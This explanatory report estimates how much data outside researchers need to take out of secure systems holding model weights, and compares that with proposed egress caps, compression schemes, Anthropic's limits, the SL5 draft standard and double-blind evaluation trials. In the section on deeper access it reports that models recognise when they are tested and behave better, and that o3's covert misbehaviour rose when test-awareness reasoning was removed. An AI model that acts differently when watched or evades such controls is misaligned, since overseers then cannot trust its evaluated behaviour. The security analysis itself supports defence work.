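# How much data evaluation and interpretability researchers need to take out of the systems that hold a model's weights

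## What do researchers take out, and why does its size matter?

Evaluation researchers test what a large language model can do and how it behaves. Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside the model to find out how it produces that behaviour. When the developer keeps the model private, both groups have to work on the developer's machines and need to take some of their results out. A research paper takes up a few megabytes and a large model about a terabyte, which is a million megabytes. A recording of the model's internal activity while it reads can be larger than the model. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a complete recording outgrows the model after about 196,000 tokens of text, roughly one long novel.

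The sizes matter because some developers and security standards limit how much data may leave the isolated machines that hold a model (the weight enclave), so that nobody can copy the model out. This limit, called an egress cap, can be a rate, in bytes per day, or a total. A project's information budget is the total number of bytes it may take out under a cap.

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, define access as the ability to interact with AI systems, "including model internals", and value it because it makes external research and assessment possible. They list preventing model theft as a separate open problem and acknowledge that broad access to some systems may conflict with keeping those systems secure. Under an egress cap, which limits how much data can leave a system, whether the two conflict depends on how many bytes the research needs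 and how many the cap allows.

### Weights, tokens and activations

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every user and question. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's permission.

The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, measured 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English, so one token of plain English text takes about four bytes.

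The calculation runs through a stack of layers. Each token enters as a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer computes something from that list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the token's list. This running list is the residual stream, and its length is the model's width. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one point inside it for one token. The number of weights is fixed, but the model computes new activations for every token, so a researcher can keep recording them as long as there is text to feed in.

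Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. At two bytes per number, the sizes come out as follows:

- one activation at one layer: 16,384 × 2 = 32,768 bytes
- one token at every layer: 126 × 32,768 = 4,128,768 bytes, or about 4.13 MB

The token was four bytes of text, so the full recording is about a million times as large. The weights take up 810 GB, and dividing that by 4.13 MB gives the 196,000 tokens mentioned above.

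A researcher can record far less than that. For its geometric measurements, *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), a study of 18 open-weight models, recorded activations at every layer but only at the last token of each prompt, from which the model predicts the next token. For one of the models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, that is 80 × 8,192 values at 2 bytes each, or about 1.3 MB per prompt, regardless of the prompt's length. Recording every token of a thousand-token prompt would produce a thousand times as much data.

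Researchers also train probes, dictionaries and transcoders on activations. A probe is a small classifier that detects one property, such as whether a statement the model is reading is true. A dictionary is a larger network, usually a sparse autoencoder, that rewrites each activation as a few active features out of many. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a language or a topic. A transcoder resembles a dictionary, but researchers train it to imitate the computation of one part of the model. All three consist of learned numbers, as a model does, so their file sizes also follow from their dimensions.

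### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so it uses practically all of its weights to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of most layers with many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The Llama Team considered this design but chose a dense one to make training more stable.

By contrast, *Kimi K2 Base*, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has one trillion parameters, of which only 32 billion are active for any one token, according to its model card. Each token passes through 8 of 384 experts, plus one shared expert that every token uses. The card's dimensions imply that each expert has about 44 million parameters, in three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers. Of the 61 layers, 60 contain experts, and 44 million × 384 × 60 comes to 1.01 trillion. Nearly all of the model's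 parameters are therefore in its experts, most of which are idle at any given moment. The enclave still has to hold them all, because the next token may use any of them.

Developers can add experts to a model without widening its residual stream, so a model with more parameters can produce less activation data per token. Kimi K2 has about two and a half times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, but less than half its width and about half its layers. Recording the residual stream at every layer of Kimi K2 takes 61 × 7,168 × 2 bytes, or 0.87 MB, per token, around a fifth of the Llama figure. If a cap is a fixed percentage of model size, researchers could therefore export activations for many more tokens from Kimi K2 than from Llama.

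Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a successor to Kimi K2 with 2.8 trillion parameters, 896 experts and 93 layers. The model's width is still 7,168, so an activation at one layer is the same size as in Kimi K2.

### How to compute model size

Model size is the number of bytes that the stored weights occupy:

model size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

One megabyte (MB) here is 10^6 bytes, one gigabyte (GB) is 10^9 and one terabyte (TB) is 10^12. Some operating systems count in powers of two instead and would display Llama's 810 GB as 754. Unless stated otherwise, every number stored for weights, activations, probes and dictionaries takes 2 bytes (16 bits). This is realistic for research, since 16 of the 18 models in the 2026 study of residual streams ran at 16 bits.

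The developer chooses how many bytes to use per parameter, though, and that choice changes model size a good deal. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Beyond Release* that Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 405 GB at 8 bits. They also count 123 GB of working memory for a conversation of the maximum length, which is used to run the model and isn't part of model size as defined here.

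A developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit weights halves the model's size, and so halves any egress cap defined as a share of it. This is awkward for researchers because the activations they take out do not necessarily shrink too. Kimi K3, for example, uses 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations, so each number in an activation takes about twice the space of a weight.

### The reference models

Three models serve as yardsticks for the calculations in later sections. The model sizes in the table are calculated from the published parameter counts.

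| Model | Design | Parameters | Layers | Width | Bytes per parameter | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | dense | 27 billion | 62 | 5,376 | 2 | 54 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | dense | 405 billion | 126 | 16,384 | 2 | 810 GB |
| Kimi K2 | mixture of experts | 1 trillion (32 billion active) | 61 | 7,168 | about 1 | about 1 TB |

The 54 GB for Google's Gemma is based on a rounded count of 27 billion parameters. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 417 million for the part that processes images, 1,416 million for the table that turns tokens into numbers, and 25,600 million for the rest. These add up to 27.4 billion parameters, or 54.9 GB, which is less than 2% larger. Kimi K2 is the only model whose size isn't calculated at two bytes per parameter, because Moonshot AI distributes it in an 8-bit format. At two bytes per parameter, it would take up 2 TB.

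Parameter count alone is a poor guide to activation size, even among dense models. Gemma 2 27B, the predecessor of Gemma 3 27B, has almost the same number of parameters but only 46 layers and a width of 4,608. Recording one token at every layer takes 0.42 MB in Gemma 2 27B and 0.67 MB in Gemma 3 27B, over 50% more.

Anyone can download these models, so they don't need an egress cap. They stand in for the private models that caps are meant to protect, whose dimensions are mostly secret. Solaiman and colleagues had the same problem when they compared what it takes to host four leading models. They could calculate the requirements for the two open-weight models, but found no public hosting information for GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is therefore uncertain how well the yardsticks fit a current private model, and the best available check is to look at the largest open models.

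As of late 2026, the largest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of Kimi K3 with further training. Moonshot AI announced it on October 24, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of the weights on November 5. It has 2.8 trillion parameters according to its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, though news reports often put it in the "three-trillion class". Its weights take up 5.6 TB at 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 TB at 4 bits, figures also given in 问舟 (2026), *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Before Kimi K3 appeared in July, the largest Chinese models were Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Each has 1.6 trillion parameters according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, or 3.2 TB at 16 bits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its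 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported that the French company Mistral released the weights of its one-trillion-parameter Large 4 in October. Those weights take up 2 TB at 16 bits.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters as Kimi K2, but its parameters take up only half a byte each, so it needs only about 1.4 times as much storage. Kimi K2 is therefore a less dated reference point than its parameter count suggests.

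### The kinds of export

From the smallest to the largest, these are the things that researchers may want to take out of a weight enclave:

1. Scores, the numbers that sum up an evaluation, such as the share of tasks a model solved.
2. Probes, usually one small set of learned numbers for each property.
3. Papers and reports, including their figures. The figures usually account for most of the bytes.
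4. Transcripts, the full records of evaluation runs, with the prompts, the generated text, the calls the model made to outside tools and the results that came back.
5. Dictionaries and transcoders, which grow with the model's width and with the number of features.
6. Recorded activations, which grow with the number of tokens, the number of layers and the width.

Evaluation work mostly produces scores, papers and transcripts. Interpretability work adds the other three. The order by size holds in typical cases, but neighbouring kinds overlap. The transcripts of a large evaluation can be larger than a small dictionary, and activations from one layer, taken at the last token of a hundred prompts, can fit in an email attachment.

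## What limits have been proposed, and how much do they let out?

Model weights are so large that a defender can make copying them slow just by restricting how many bytes leave the machines that hold them. Most other files worth stealing, such as a company's emails or source code, are small enough for an intruder to copy in minutes without a noticeable rise in network traffic. Ryan Greenblatt worked out the idea of upload limits in detail in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), though he expected that security specialists already knew the basic version.

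The size of a model's weights gives little protection unless outgoing data is capped. The 810 GB of Llama 3.1 405B could be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in 1.8 hours. A much slower connection helps even if every other defence fails, because an attacker in full control of the computers inside still has to send the weights through it. The defender only has to count bytes in one place, without distinguishing malicious traffic from legitimate traffic. Greenblatt suggests several independent counters on the outgoing cable, and a cable physically incapable of high speeds. Someone could still steal the storage devices, so a cap has to come with guards and searches.

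### Rate caps and total caps

A rate cap fixes how many bytes may leave per day. If S is the model size and r the permitted rate, copying out the whole model takes at least

time to copy = S / r

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Roy Rinberg, 2026) uses the example of a single wire that carries 100 GB a day. At that rate, copying Llama 3.1 405B takes 8.1 days, Kimi K2 about ten days, and Gemma 3 27B, at 54 GB, 13 hours. A cap of 2.7 GB a day (1 TB / 365) would make copying a 1 TB model take a year.

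A rate cap only delays a theft, so its value depends on somebody noticing before the theft is complete. Rinberg describes it as a way to give the people and systems that detect intrusions more time. An attacker who can take the whole model in one quick operation doesn't have to worry about being caught, and a rate cap prevents such a quick theft.

A total cap fixes how many bytes may leave over a whole project, or over the whole life of a model. It is convenient to set it as a fraction f of model size:

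information budget = f × S

With f at 1%, a project on Llama 3.1 405B may take out 8.1 GB in total, whether it lasts a week or a year. As long as f stays well below 1, an attacker cannot take the full weights out through the capped connection, however long they try.

A total budget can be converted into a daily rate, and a rate into a budget. A budget of f × S spread evenly over D days is a rate of f × S / D, and copying the whole model at that rate would take D / f days, whatever the model's size. A 90-day project with a 1% budget could send out 90 MB a day from Llama 3.1 405B, and copying the model at that rate would take 9,000 days, or about 25 years. Rinberg's 100 GB a day adds up to 9 TB over 90 days, eleven times the size of Llama's weights.

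### How much a model in service has to send out

A cap on outgoing data has to allow at least as much as the model's users need. For a model that serves the public, that means all the text it writes for them, so whether the proposal works depends on how large that text is compared with the weights.

Greenblatt estimates that the servers running a developer's most powerful model will, over the model's lifetime, probably emit no more than "a few orders of magnitude" (factors of ten) more data than the model's own size. He reasons from the Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule of thumb for dividing a training budget between model size and training text, under which a developer trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. A developer that expected to run the model on more than ten or a hundred times as much text as it was trained on would probably do better to spend the money on training a better model.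 This puts the ceiling on lifetime use at roughly 200 to 2,000 tokens per parameter. Most of those tokens are input, and the servers don't need to send users' prompts back to them. Greenblatt therefore thinks the model might generate only about as many tokens as it has parameters, or even fewer.

He calls this ratio the main source of uncertainty in the proposal and says developers could forecast it better from their private figures. The argument also doesn't cover cheaper models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which developers keep small to serve a huge number of requests. Their weights take up little data compared with their output, so a cap protects them poorly.

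Greenblatt assumed that GPT-6, then hypothetical, would have 100 TB of weights and would write a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the eight billion people on earth, or 8 × 10^14 tokens in total. How the size of this output compares with that of the weights depends on how many bits each token takes up when it leaves the system. The first two rows below are calculated from his assumptions, and the third is his own case.

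| Size of each generated token | Total output | Output as a share of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bytes (plain text) | 3,200 TB | 32 times |
| 1 bit | 100 TB | 100% |
| 0.1 bit | 10 TB | 10% |

Tokens can shrink this much because a second, weaker model can predict most of them. The operator runs a copy of the weaker model on each side of the boundary, choosing one whose theft would do little harm. Both copies make the same predictions, so the enclave can use a technique called arithmetic coding to send only enough information to correct them. A token that the weaker model predicts with high confidence takes almost no data to send.

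Greenblatt describes 0.1 bits per token as optimistic. In an experiment for the same post, Fabien Roger trained small open models to imitate larger ones and got below 1 bit per token, but reaching 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures. The test conditions were favourable because the larger model always picked its most likely next token, while commercial services usually add some randomness. At 1 bit per token, the eight billion books would be exactly as large as the weights.

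The assumed model size matters as much. Greenblatt assumed 100 TB, about 18 times the size of the largest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which takes up 5.6 TB at 16 bits per parameter. For a 5.6 TB model, the same books would come to 1.8 times the size of the weights, even at 0.1 bits per token. Greenblatt acknowledged that more efficient training methods could make GPT-6 considerably smaller than he assumed.

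He gives about a 25% chance that the proposal can, relatively cheaply, stop attackers from extracting the weights unless they defeat the data centre's physical security. He gives about a 60% chance to the weaker claim that compressing outputs and restricting uploads is a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees. Both figures are guesses by someone who says he isn't a security expert, and no specialist had reviewed the post.

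### How compression tightens a cap

Rinberg, who studied compression with four co-authors, estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text per day and that a leading model takes up about 1 TB. A cap on outgoing data just high enough for customers' text would then let the whole model out in one day.

If compression reduces the daily volume of text, V, to a fraction c of its original size, the cap can fall to c × V, and the time to copy a model of size S rises to S / (c × V). When S is 1 TB and V is 1 TB per day, copying the model takes 1 / c days. The times below are calculated from measured values of c. The last column gives Rinberg's figures, which he rounds more cautiously.

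| Method | Compressed size as a fraction of the original | Days to copy (1 / c) | Rinberg's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1 | 1 | 1 day |
| Arithmetic coding with a general small model | 0.18 | 5.6 | 5 days |
| The same, with the small model adapted to the subject | 0.09 | 11 | 10 days |
| The strong model first rewrites its answer tersely | 0.03 | 33 | 20 days |
| A small model asks the strong one yes/no questions | 0.004 at most | 250 or more | 250 days |

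The rows aren't strictly comparable. The two arithmetic coding rows come from real conversations between users and chatbots, and the customer gets back exactly the text the strong model wrote. The last two rows come from benchmark problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and the customer gets a different text that should still contain the right answer.

In the yes/no method, a small model attempts the problem, asks the strong model ten yes/no questions about its attempt and then revises it. Each reply is one bit, so the strong model contributes only ten bits. The method recovered between 23% and 72% of the gap between the two models on easier sets of problems, and between 7% and 38% on harder ones. Rinberg says it isn't ready for production, and his figure of 250 days assumes that it always works. Adapted arithmetic coding is the better guide to what an operator could achieve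 now.

The starting figure of 1 TB a day is too low on Rinberg's own assumptions. He began with OpenRouter, which routes requests to many different models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. He assumed two bytes per token and that half the tokens were output, then multiplied by four to scale from OpenRouter to OpenAI. A trillion tokens at two bytes each take up 2 TB, but he wrote 500 GB, so the result should be 4 TB a day. At four bytes per token, the usual size of plain English text, it would be 8 TB. At 4 TB a day, every time in the table falls to a quarter, so the weights could be out in less than three days with adapted arithmetic coding. A commenter on the post used other public figures to estimate 1 to 10 TB of output per data centre per day, and the same range for the size of the weights. Rinberg largely agreed. Without compression, those ranges mean the weights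 would take between 2.4 hours and ten days to get out.

Another commenter objected that a full day is too pessimistic, because an attacker who used the entire cap would leave every customer without answers, and someone would notice. On this view, the more relevant quantity is the spare room between average traffic and the cap, which has to be set somewhat higher to handle busy periods. Greenblatt similarly argues that a cap somewhat above model size is still useful, because an attacker could probably use only a small part of the outgoing traffic without being detected.

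These savings apply only to text. Recorded activations, probes and dictionaries consist of numbers, so a language model's next-word predictions don't help compress them. If an operator lowered the cap because customers' text had become smaller, there would be less room for interpretability data, which would stay the same size.

### Caps in use at Anthropic

Anthropic introduced egress caps in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4, as part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. The caps limit the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as "preliminary" and as more experimental than the company's other new measures, most of which followed established practice elsewhere.

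Anthropic gave several reasons for its limits. To set a limit, the company had to find out how data was flowing out of its systems, which had already improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed, which implies that they were not yet that low in May 2025. It also saw the limits as preparation for possibly moving the weights to a network with no outside connection.

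By February 2026, Anthropic was describing the controls as restrictions that make the large-scale removal of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The quoted phrase appears in its *Risk Report* (2026) and its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, and its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview repeats the whole description unchanged. None of these reports gives a rate or a total. "Multi-terabyte" suggests a size of at least 2 TB, so 1% of such a model would be at least 20 GB.

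*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) is a security blogger's summary of another risk report from Anthropic. According to the blogger, an appendix on weight security lists ten controls, including egress bandwidth limits. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the bandwidth limits have known gaps. The blogger gives no figure for the limits.

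Anthropic intends these protections to stop criminals, activists, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. It treats state-backed attackers with novel techniques as out of scope, along with "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as insiders who have standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. An outside interpretability researcher working on those systems would have much the same access, so a developer might want a tighter limit on research exports than on its ordinary traffic.

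### Caps in the SL5 standard

The most detailed public requirement for an egress cap is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard that sets out what a developer would need to withstand the best-resourced state operations in the world. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The acknowledgements list security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI as contributors, which doesn't amount to an endorsement. The document is version 0.1, dated March 2026, and follows the numbering of a US government catalogue of security controls.

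Its control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", requires a physical, hardware-enforced limit on the bandwidth leaving each weight enclave, so that the limit holds even when software fails or nobody detects the attempt. The developer sets the rate low enough that copying the weights would take unacceptably long, given the model's size and the expected attackers. This is the rate cap S / r, with the developer choosing the time first and calculating r from it. Thiergart and colleagues don't suggest a time or a rate, and an appendix lists the specific thresholds as an open question.

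The control depends on an explicit assumption that protected models are "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". Where this doesn't hold, the standard calls for alternative controls. The assumption is safe for scores and papers, but it can fail for interpretability, where recorded activations can be larger than the model. The standard's main solution is to keep work that needs high data volumes, including interpretability, inside the enclave and to reduce the results there before they leave, for instance by aggregating them.

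Transfers above the limit have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues discuss this for training a model across several sites, and it is unclear whether a large research dataset could be moved the same way. An outside researcher would also face a second boundary, because the enclaves sit within a larger protected network that has no connection to the outside world. SC-7(10) limits what passes from the enclave into that network, so data that clears the cap would still have to leave the network to reach the researcher.

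How low the cap could be also depends on the intended use of an SL5 enclave. The standard's primary case is a developer close to automating AI research, whose model earns more through internal work than through sales to customers. Such an enclave sends out far less text than a public service. An 8.1 GB research export is less than 1% of Rinberg's 1 TB of customer text a day. In an enclave that serves no customers, the same export might be one of the month's largest outbound transfers, and the operator would have to deliberately allow for it when setting the cap.

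### Three illustrative caps

None of these proposals specifies how many bytes outside researchers may take out. The SL5 draft and Anthropic's published descriptions of its controls contain no such figure, though one could exist in a private agreement or a less prominent document. The closest figure is Rinberg's estimate of the amount of data that roughly twenty AI safety researchers receive from models in a week, which describes their usage and is not a limit.

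Because no budget has been published, this report tests research exports against three assumed caps, which limit a project's total exports to 0.1%, 1% or 10% of model size. The caps are illustrative, and no developer or standard has proposed them.

| Model | Model size | 0.1% cap | 1% cap | 10% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 54 GB | 54 MB | 540 MB | 5.4 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 810 MB | 8.1 GB | 81 GB |
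| Kimi K2 | about 1 TB | 1 GB | 10 GB | 100 GB |

The highest cap, 10% of model size for a single research project, is generous. In Greenblatt's optimistic case, that share was enough to hold a book for every person on earth. Ten projects at this cap could together take out as many bytes as the model contains, as could a hundred at 1% or a thousand at 0.1%. An operator worried about the sum would have to set one total for all projects and divide it among them, so a developer that works with many outside teams has reason to prefer the lower caps. The lowest cap is tight for a small model, since 54 MB holds perhaps a dozen papers with their figures.

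A percentage cap is also ambiguous unless it specifies how the model's size is measured. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, a 1% cap is 56 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 14 GB at 4 bits. Weights can be compressed to fewer bytes than they take up in the developer's usual format, so an operator setting a real cap has to base it on the compressed size.

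## What have outside researchers been allowed to take out so far?

Outside researchers have mostly taken text and scores away from private models. Several organisations have tested secure environments for evaluation since 2024, and their published accounts describe exporting prompts, responses and results. None reports that recorded activations from a private model left the environment. The accounts also don't give export sizes, so the sizes in this section are estimates.

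### What researchers ask for

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), by Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager, was an early study of what researchers need. According to the summary in Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), the study's list of access types includes sampling a model's outputs, inspecting its internals, fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples) and modifying it. Bucknall and Trager found "little clarity" about which functions would help researchers most. These uses produce different files. Sampling produces text, while inspection can produce activations. A fine-tuned or modified model can stay inside the enclave while the researcher exports only their measurements of it.

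*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators. The levels are meant to clarify the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. They also cover documentation, but the files evaluators could take out depend mainly on access to the model itself. The paper lists what evaluators can see and do but doesn't discuss what they can take out, so the last column below is inferred from that list.

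| Level | Access to the model | Files a study would export |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Transcripts, scores, a report |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see token probabilities and some activations, and fine-tune on chosen data | The same, plus tables of probabilities, activations from a few layers, probes |
| AL3, white-box | See and change all activations, compute gradients, fine-tune with a custom training objective | The same, plus recordings from many layers, gradients, dictionaries and transcoders |

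The access level is a poor guide to the size of the export. At AL2, a researcher might save the probability of each token the model wrote, which adds two bytes to the roughly four bytes of text per token. They might instead save the logits, the raw scores that the model gives to every possible next token. Gemma 3 27B has 1,416 million parameters in its token table and a width of 5,376, so the table covers about 263,000 tokens. At two bytes per score, the logits for one token take up 0.53 MB, nearly as much as the 0.67 MB for the residual stream across all layers. The 1% cap for Gemma, 540 MB, would hold full logits for only about a thousand tokens. Saving only the twenty highest scores and their token numbers would take roughly 120 bytes per token.

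Gradients, which belong to AL3, can be larger still. A gradient measures how much a chosen result would change if each number in the model changed slightly. A gradient for all the weights has one number per weight, so at two bytes per number, the file for Llama 3.1 405B would be as large as the model itself.

Hurel and colleagues adopted the three levels but drew some boundaries differently. For example, they place the model's raw reasoning text at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues place it at AL1. A contract that grants "AL2 access" would therefore need to list the files researchers may take out.

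If the cap is a daily rate, how much evaluators can take out also depends on how long the evaluation lasts. The European code's suggested minimum is 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the cap were low enough that copying a 1 TB model would take a year, evaluators could take out about 19 GB in seven days or about 77 GB in 28 calendar days.

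Evaluators now ask for deeper access because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), sets out the minimum access they need: raw reasoning text, fine-tuning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools, and intermediate activations. Apollo and AVERI also ask developers to share any methods they use internally to suppress a model's awareness of being tested.

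The experiments behind this request needed deep access, but their results take up very little data. When Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to remove passages in which the model o3 reasoned about being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Anthropic studied Claude Mythos Preview using probes and a tool that puts activations into words. It found unspoken awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, and expressed awareness at 0.8%. Researchers who ask for activations may therefore only need to compute with them inside the enclave and export a few percentages. They would need to export the activations themselves to try new methods on them later or to let others check the work.

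*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that most evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems.

### The 2024 test with a stand-in model

In the trials, "enclave" has a narrower meaning than "weight enclave" does in the earlier sections. A hardware enclave is a protected part of a computer whose processor encrypts everything in memory, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. The processor also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. Outsiders can check this fingerprint before they send any data, a step called attestation.

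Neither function limits how much data comes out. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that untrusted software inside a hardware enclave could copy a user's data to the outside. Both parties therefore have to agree on the software beforehand and restrict its ability to send messages.

Hardware enclaves appeal to developers, who want to keep their weights private, and to evaluators, who want to keep their test questions out of future training data. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that outside evaluation has to protect both the weights and the test questions.

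*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a test that OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The test used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows from the public CAMEL-bio dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions. It ran on an Nvidia H100 processor in Microsoft's cloud.

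A researcher first wrote the evaluation code using made-up versions of the model and the data, then submitted it with policies for its inputs, outputs and running conditions. Staff on both sides reviewed and signed the code and policies without seeing the other side's confidential material. The enclave then ran the code, sent the results to the researcher who had started the job, and shut down. The whole process took 28 minutes, of which loading, running and returning the results took 71 seconds.

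The account doesn't give the size of the results, but the test was small enough to calculate a ceiling for the text. GPT-2 can process at most 1,024 tokens at a time. If the researcher received all five prompts and answers, and each pair filled that space, the export would have been:

5 × 1,024 tokens × 4 bytes = 20,480 bytes, or about 20 KB

Even the smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and takes up 248 MB, so 20 KB is less than 0.01% of the model's size. A 0.1% cap would have allowed twelve times as much. The test showed that two organisations could approve a joint computation in under half an hour, but a byte limit would not have affected it.

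### The 2026 evaluations of Gemini

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such evaluations of a private model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI ran one with unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other with its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

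*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the test prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the responses either.

Exactly what came out of the enclave is less clear. A diagram by Trask and colleagues shows aggregate metrics going to the evaluator. But in describing AVERI's run, they write that AVERI decrypted the prompts and outputs and that its staff evaluated the outputs, which implies that AVERI received the full text of the responses. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a few figures. Nobody published a safety score for the model. For the Singaporean run, the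 published accounts describe the subject of the prompts but not the form of the results.

The procedure requires both parties to approve the code before it runs. Each may black out sections that contain trade secrets, as long as the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network. Some of Google's code was neither open to inspection nor checked against the list, because rebuilding the model from open-source components would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than the design intends.

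These gaps mainly affect whether the evaluators' prompts stay secret. An egress cap instead guards against an evaluator's code carrying weights out. Google relied on reviewing the code to prevent this, and Trask and colleagues mention no limit on how many bytes could leave.

They also don't report the number of prompts, but the hardware lets us estimate roughly how many a cap of 0.1% of the weights' size would have allowed. The evaluation ran on one processor with 80 GB of memory, so the weights probably took up less than that. A prompt and response totalling 1,000 tokens take up about 4 KB as text. If the model filled the whole memory, the cap would be 80 MB, enough for 20,000 such exchanges. If the model took up only 8 GB, the cap would still allow 2,000, so a small evaluation would have fitted in either case.

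*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a separate prototype that ran standard audit benchmarks in hardware enclaves. It used Llama 3.1, whose weights are public, so it too provides little evidence of what a developer would let researchers take out of a private system.

### Pour Demain's design for access to activations

Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, has designed an enclave that would let evaluators record a model's activations, steer the model by changing them, study which of its expert subnetworks it uses and compute gradients for its inputs. Separate controls would restrict and monitor the data that evaluators export. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the design and a test of it. McCann-Sayles and Verma both work with Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

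For the test, Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight processors. It attached vllm-lens, a tool from the UK institute that copies out activations as each layer runs. With the tool attached, the enclave's encryption slowed the model by 33% to 38%, compared with 5% to 7% in ordinary use. Most of the extra delay arose because the tool requires a slower way of running the model, in which the main processor sends many more separate instructions over an encrypted link.

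The test showed that researchers can record activations from a very large model inside a hardware enclave with tolerable overhead. McCann-Sayles and Verma say that Pour Demain also demonstrated its access controls, but they don't describe what data left the enclave or how much.

Export controls matter much more here than in the tests that exported text. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.1 is 744 GB, so a 1% cap would allow 7.4 GB. At Kimi K2's rate of 0.87 MB per token across all layers, that would cover about 8,500 tokens, or a few dozen pages of text.

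*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* outlines a closely matching design. Evaluators would work through a standard interface that gives them analytical signals but hides the raw weights, and a "governed egress pipeline" would limit how much they could extract. The paper describes the encryption hardware as ready for production and the evaluator interface as still needing to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also notes a general gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

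### Why these trials don't test an egress cap

A cap on exports matters only when researchers want to take out more than it allows, and the exports in the GPT-2 and Gemini tests were probably far too small for that. Pour Demain's test involved data that could have exceeded a cap, but anyone can download GLM-5.1, so nobody needed to protect its weights. A real test would need a private model, an enforced byte limit and a study that depends on activations, and no published trial combines all three.

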